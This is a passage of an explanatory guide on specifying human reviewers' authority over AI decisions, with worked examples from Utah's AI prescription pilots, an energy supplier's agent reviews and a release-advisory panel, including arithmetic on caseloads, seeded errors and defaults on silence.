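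Auditors can also use records to check reviewers afterwards. The August draft would have required a company to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available to her, her decision and a written justification. An auditor could then see that one reviewer confirmed 60 rejections in an hour, or gave the same reason for all of them.

But people can produce every item on that list without thinking about the case. Training certificates and timestamps show that a review took place, and the reviewer may have written the justification after accepting the machine's answer. The clinicians whom the AI misled about knee injuries could have supplied all of this paperwork. A language model can also write a plausible, case-specific justification in seconds, so even detailed reasons are weaker evidence than they used to be.

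Documentation will probably improve the worst reviews, where nobody looked at anything, but help much less where a conscientious reviewer defers too readily to the tool. No one has yet published a comparison of documented and undocumented reviews under these laws. Colorado could produce one by having auditors re-decide a random sample of reviewed cases without seeing the tool's output or the reviewer's answer. A company can do the same now, and also plant a few errors for its reviewers to catch. If they miss most of them, the company should fix the review before relying on it in front of a regulator.

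## Writing the reviewer's authority into the design: a worked specification

Writing down what the reviewer may do makes a review easier to build and repair, but official templates tend to ask for too little. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) asks agencies to record what people must review, who may review it and who is responsible for final approval. Before releasing anything, the reviewer should be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me." Logging the reviews and auditing the log are both optional. An agency can often count an approval it already requires, such as signing off a document or closing a ticket, as the review.

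This makes somebody accountable, but it doesn't specify how many documents she may receive in a day, what happens to those she hasn't finished, or who may overrule her. Oregon asks for more detail for higher-risk uses but leaves agencies to decide what to add. An agency could complete the template and still blame a reviewer for outputs she had no time to read.

### Nine fields to fill in

| Field | What to write | What goes wrong if it is blank |
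|---|---|---|
| Question | One question that the reviewer can answer from the evidence, and the answers she may give | Reviewers answer different questions, and the decision-maker picks the reading that suits him. |
| Level of authority | One of the five levels, from comment to sole decision, for each type of action | The reviewer and the decision-maker each think the other is deciding. |
| Who may overrule, and on what grounds | A named post and a short list of grounds | Whoever is in the greatest hurry overrules her. |
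| Reasons | Who writes them, by when, and where they are published | Overruling costs nothing, and the reviewer never learns whether she was wrong. |
| Default on silence | Whether the case proceeds, waits or goes to someone else, and after how long | A programmer's choice of timeout becomes the company's policy. |
| Time and caseload | Minutes per case, the most cases one person may get in a day, and what happens above that number | The volume grows until reviewers can only click. |
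| Access to evidence | What she sees, in what order, and what else she may ask for | She judges the model's summary of the case instead of the case. |
| Protection from dismissal | Who can remove or reassign her, and who else must agree | She learns which objections harm her career and stops raising them. |
| Triggers for a redesign | The measures, their thresholds, and who must act by when | Everyone can see that the review is failing, but nobody has to do anything. |

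A careless entry in one field can cancel another. A veto has little effect if cases proceed after an hour without an answer, and a strict list of grounds for overruling limits nothing if it includes "business need". Before anyone signs the document, the designer should test all of it on a few imaginary cases, including one that arrives on a Friday evening.

### Utah's acne pilot

The reviewer's authority can also change over time, as it does in a Utah pilot that began in October 2026. Adults there can get a first prescription for acne from an AI system run by Nolla Health. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with their phones, and the system chooses from a set of pre-approved topical treatments. It doesn't handle severe acne. Under a one-year agreement, the state relaxes some of its usual rules for the company.

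Physicians do less at each stage. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the most detailed account, drawing on the company's own post.

| Stage | What physicians do | Their authority over a prescription | If they don't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. | A veto | The patient waits. |
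| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. | A chance to correct a treatment that the patient may have started | The treatment continues. |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation. | None over most prescriptions, unless something goes wrong | Nothing changes. |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. With weekly review, a patient could use the wrong cream for seven days before a physician noticed, compared with one day under daily review.

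In the second and third stages, the physicians mainly influence what the company may do next. According to ABC News, Nolla can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the system in 95% of cases, there are no serious adverse events and the state approves in writing. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also requires all parties to sign any change to the safety protocol. The company therefore needs the state's agreement to loosen the review, but the state also needs the company's signature to amend the protocol and tighten it.

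The 95% threshold is weaker than it looks. Nolla said before the pilot that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, so the system may have been above the threshold on the first day. Physicians who approved every recommendation without reading it would produce 100% agreement. The company's chief medical adviser is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. He may be scrupulous, but his company's progress depends on how often he and his colleagues agree with its product.

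The figure also depends on whose opinion counts. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, and with 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* The system would miss Nolla's threshold at 91% and meet it at 97%. A specification should define which figure counts before anyone sees either one.

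### What should justify the next stage

Before physicians give up their veto, the state should know whether it has been stopping bad prescriptions. In the first stage, the two physicians could each write down a treatment before seeing the system's. If they agree with each other in 90% of cases but approve 98% of the system's prescriptions, they are probably accepting some that they wouldn't have written. The company could also mix in 50 invented patients for whom the proposed treatment is wrong. If the physicians caught 45 of these errors, the catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%, and their approval of a real prescription would be some evidence that it was sound.

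The seriousness of the disagreements matters more than their number. At 95% agreement, 500 patients could produce 25 disagreements. If all 25 were about the strength of a cream, they would not be a concern, but five prescriptions for drugs the patient is allergic to should stop the pilot. Doctronic already grades its disagreements by risk, and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports none above "minor-to-moderate". Cautious mistakes, such as unnecessary referrals, need a separate count because they waste doctors' time but don't endanger patients. Clinicians thought only 69% of the cases Doctronic's system referred to a doctor needed referring.

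If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 500 patients, that limit falls to 0.6%. The state should also start the follow-up period when the last patient joins, since someone who enrolled in the fourth week may have used the treatment for only a few days.

Before the third stage, a designer should check whether a sample would reveal a fault in time. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 of them share a fault. A 10% sample would miss all 10 about one month in three. Moving on makes sense only if other routes, such as messages from patients, revealed the problems in the second stage as reliably as the physician's review did. The conditions ABC News lists are all for moving forward, so a designer copying this scheme should add one for moving back. For example, one serious event or a new version of the AI model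 could restore the veto for the next 100 patients.

The Doctronic pilot has larger stages. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they go out and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5% to 10% each month. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, counts this review among the pilot's meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) names the benchmarks, including how often physicians agree with the AI, and sets no figure for any of them. Nolla's thresholds are better because an outsider can tell whether the company has met them.

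The Doctronic agreement also protects physicians from action by the state licensing division if their only role in a renewal is to be its "named prescriber". Pharmacists learn that an AI produced the renewal, and patients can still sue the company. But a physician's name on a prescription normally implies that she has made a judgement, and under this agreement she may not have made one.

Utah's medical licensing board, which only advises the state, complained in a letter on 20 April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members wanted the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

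That is a proper reply, since it is specific and anyone can check it. But the reason stops applying in the pilot's second phase, when renewals go out before a physician has seen them. The state has invited the board to look at the data as they arrive. A better specification would require the state to give a new answer to the board's question before the second phase begins.

### A company with 20,000 actions a day

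The Utah physicians will review a few hundred patients over a period of months, but AI agents can produce that many cases in a morning. Suppose an energy supplier uses agents to manage its customers' accounts. The agents take 20,000 actions a day, mostly refunds, letters and changes to payment plans. Software sends the riskiest 1% to human reviewers, who need six minutes to review each one properly.

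- 20,000 × 1% = 200 cases a day
- 200 × 6 minutes = 20 hours a day, or four people reviewing for five hours each

In practice, the company needs a fifth reviewer. Four can handle 200 cases a day, but if the number of cases varies by chance around 200, it will exceed that on nearly half of all days, and one sick reviewer cuts capacity to 150.

Suppose that, after a complaint, a manager who still has four reviewers tries to be more careful by sending them 5% of actions instead of 1%. Oversight nominally increases fivefold, but the reviewers' 20 hours are now divided among 1,000 cases, which leaves 72 seconds for each.

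If the reviewers keep taking six minutes per case, they finish 200 cases and leave 800 unanswered, so the default for unanswered cases determines 80% of the outcomes. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 flagged actions are harmful and that a reviewer who takes six minutes catches 75% of the harmful actions she reviews.

| Default on silence | What happens to the 800 unanswered cases |
|---|---|
| The action proceeds. | About 16 harmful actions go ahead unread, along with 784 harmless ones. |
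| The action waits. | Customers wait for 784 harmless actions, and the backlog after five days is 4,000 cases, or 20 days' work. |
| The company refuses the action. | The company stops 16 harmful actions and wrongly refuses 784 customers. |

If actions proceed by default and the reviewers take cases in order of arrival, they will see about 4 of the 20 harmful actions and stop 3. Before the change, they saw the riskiest 200 actions. If those included 12 of the 20 harmful ones, the reviewers would have stopped 9, so the manager has made the company less safe by asking people to review more.

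The reviewers could instead spend 72 seconds on every case. To stop 9 harmful actions, they would then need to catch 45% of all the harmful ones, and nobody should assume they can without testing it. Spending six minutes on each of the 1,000 cases would take 100 hours of reviewing a day, or 20 people.

A single default for every action is also a mistake. Suppose the company could easily undo 900 of the 1,000 flagged actions, such as a letter about a tariff, but not the other 100, such as closing an account. If those 100 wait for a reviewer and are reviewed first, the same four people can examine all of them in 10 hours of review time. They can spend the other 10 hours on the riskiest 100 of the rest. The remaining 800 proceed unread, but the company can reverse them.

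The company goes back to flagging 1%, hires the fifth reviewer and fills in the specification.

| Field | The energy supplier's entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "Did the customer ask for this, or does the contract require it?" The answers are yes, no and can't tell. |
| Level of authority | Advice that stands unless overruled with reasons. "No" and "can't tell" both stop the action. |
| Who may overrule | The head of complaints, if the reviewer misread the file or lacked a relevant fact. Cost and delay are not grounds. |
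| Reasons | A reply to the objection, in the file and sent to the reviewer the same day. An outside auditor reads 20 a month and can reverse the decisions. The company publishes the totals every quarter. |
| Default on silence | Actions that the company can undo proceed after four hours. Others wait, and go to an on-call manager in compliance after a day. |
| Time and caseload | Six minutes a case, and at most 50 cases per reviewer per day. |
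| Access to evidence | The customer's messages, the contract and the account history first, and the agent's explanation afterwards. The reviewer may telephone the customer. |
| Protection from dismissal | Reviewers work for the head of compliance and have no targets for speed or approvals. Removing one needs the consent of the board's audit committee. |
| Triggers for a redesign | The catch rate on seeded errors falls below 70% in a month, silence decides more than 5% of cases, the company upholds fewer than half of serious objections, or the model changes. The head of compliance must propose a repair within two weeks. |

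The question is deliberately narrow because a broader one, such as "Is this action appropriate?", could lead one reviewer to consider the customer and another the company's costs. The third answer matters because a reviewer limited to yes or no will be tempted to say yes when the file is incomplete.

The head of complaints is a good person to have the power to overrule reviewers because he has to deal with the customers if he is wrong. The head of the agent programme would have the opposite incentive. If reviewers object to 20 actions a day and the head of complaints overrules a quarter of them, he has to write five replies a day, which is manageable.

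Five reviewers can handle 250 cases a day, so the company can add 30 to the usual 200. Ten of the added cases are seeded errors, or about 200 a month. If the reviewers' true catch rate is 75%, the monthly figure will fall below 70% by chance about once in 20 months, so the trigger will rarely cause false alarms.

The other 20 are a random sample of the actions that the software didn't flag. If a month's 400 cases contain nothing harmful, up to 0.75% of unflagged actions could still be harmful, which would be about 150 a day that no reviewer sees. After a year and 5,000 clean cases, the upper limit falls to about 12 a day. If actions like these could do serious harm, the company should limit what the agents may do rather than rely on reviewers to find the problem.

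This document could also help the company show a regulator that its reviewers had time and authority, provided that the daily records match it.

### A panel that advises on a release

A panel that reviews a few major releases a year doesn't have too many cases to handle, so its designer can concentrate on what happens when it objects. Suppose five specialists advise an AI company on whether to release each new model. The company is choosing between giving them a veto and letting their objection stand unless the chief executive overrules it and publishes the reasons.

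Suppose that over several years the panel objects to 12 releases, of which 2 would do serious harm and 10 would be fine. Under a veto, the company stops all 12. Under the other rule, the chief executive overrules 7 of the 10 mistaken objections but also 1 of the 2 correct ones. The veto therefore prevents one more harmful release and blocks seven more sound ones. The veto is the better rule if a harmful release is more than seven times as bad as a wrongly blocked one.

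Blocking seven sound releases is probably too great a loss to accept for an update that the company can withdraw in a day, but not for published model weights. The company can give the panel a veto over releases that can't be withdrawn and use published reasons for the rest.

Each rule needs more detail to work. If the panel has a veto, it should have to state what evidence would change its mind, because otherwise an objection can outlast the problem that caused it. If the chief executive has to publish his reasons, he should do so at least a week before the release, while customers, employees and directors can still respond. If the full reasons would help someone misuse the model, he can give them to the board and an outside evaluator, and tell the public the subject of the panel's objection and that he has withheld details.

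A panel with a veto could block a release by never answering, so if it misses its deadline, the decision should pass to the board. If a panel without a veto misses its deadline, the company may go ahead, but it should say publicly that the panel gave no opinion, so that nobody mistakes the silence for approval.

### When practice drifts from the specification

The specification describes the review as it was when it was signed. Models, staff and volumes then change, and people make small adjustments that each seem reasonable. In the Doctronic pilot, the state and the company agreed to change the order of data collection so that safety data came before data on economic and health benefits. That order is sensible, and the state disclosed the change. But a series of undisclosed changes like this could leave a review measuring something quite different from what its designers intended.

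| Sign of drift | What has probably happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| More cases reach the deadline without an answer. | The default on silence is deciding them. | Send fewer cases or add reviewers. Until then, make serious actions wait. |
| Reviewers spend less time per case and catch fewer seeded errors. | They are skimming. | Enforce the limit on cases, and check whether the screen shows what they need. |
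| Objections become rarer, although reviewers still catch seeded errors. | The model has improved, or reviewers have stopped raising objections they expect to lose. | Have an outsider recheck some approvals, and survey the reviewers anonymously. |
| Most overrulings give the same reason. | The two sides disagree about a policy, not about the cases. | Settle the policy once and write it into the reviewer's question. |
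| A refused action comes back in new words until somebody approves it. | The veto has become a delay. | Link repeated requests and return them to the first reviewer. |
| Fewer cases go to review, although the model and the work haven't changed. | Somebody has relabelled a type of action as routine. | Require the reviewers' consent to any change in what they see. |
| "Urgent" exceptions become common. | Managers use the emergency route to avoid review. | Review every exception the next day, and limit who can declare one. |
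| The decision-maker signs the advice without opening the file. | The adviser is deciding. | Give him the time and evidence to judge it, or make her the formal decision-maker and let people appeal against her decisions. |

Most of these repairs change the practice to match the document, but sometimes the document should change instead. If an adviser has been making good decisions for years while her superior signs them, forcing him to study every file may only add delay. It may be better to give her the formal authority, along with the responsibility and the appeals that go with it. If a reviewer with a veto has never had time to use it, and the company won't pay for the time, it should remove the veto from the document and stop telling customers that a person checks every case.

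An assessor can look for drift without statistics. She asks the reviewer and the decision-maker separately what happens when the reviewer objects, and who decides if the reviewer doesn't answer by the deadline. Then she traces the last ten objections to their outcomes. If the two people give different answers, or nobody can say what became of four of the ten objections, the company should repair those fields of the specification first.
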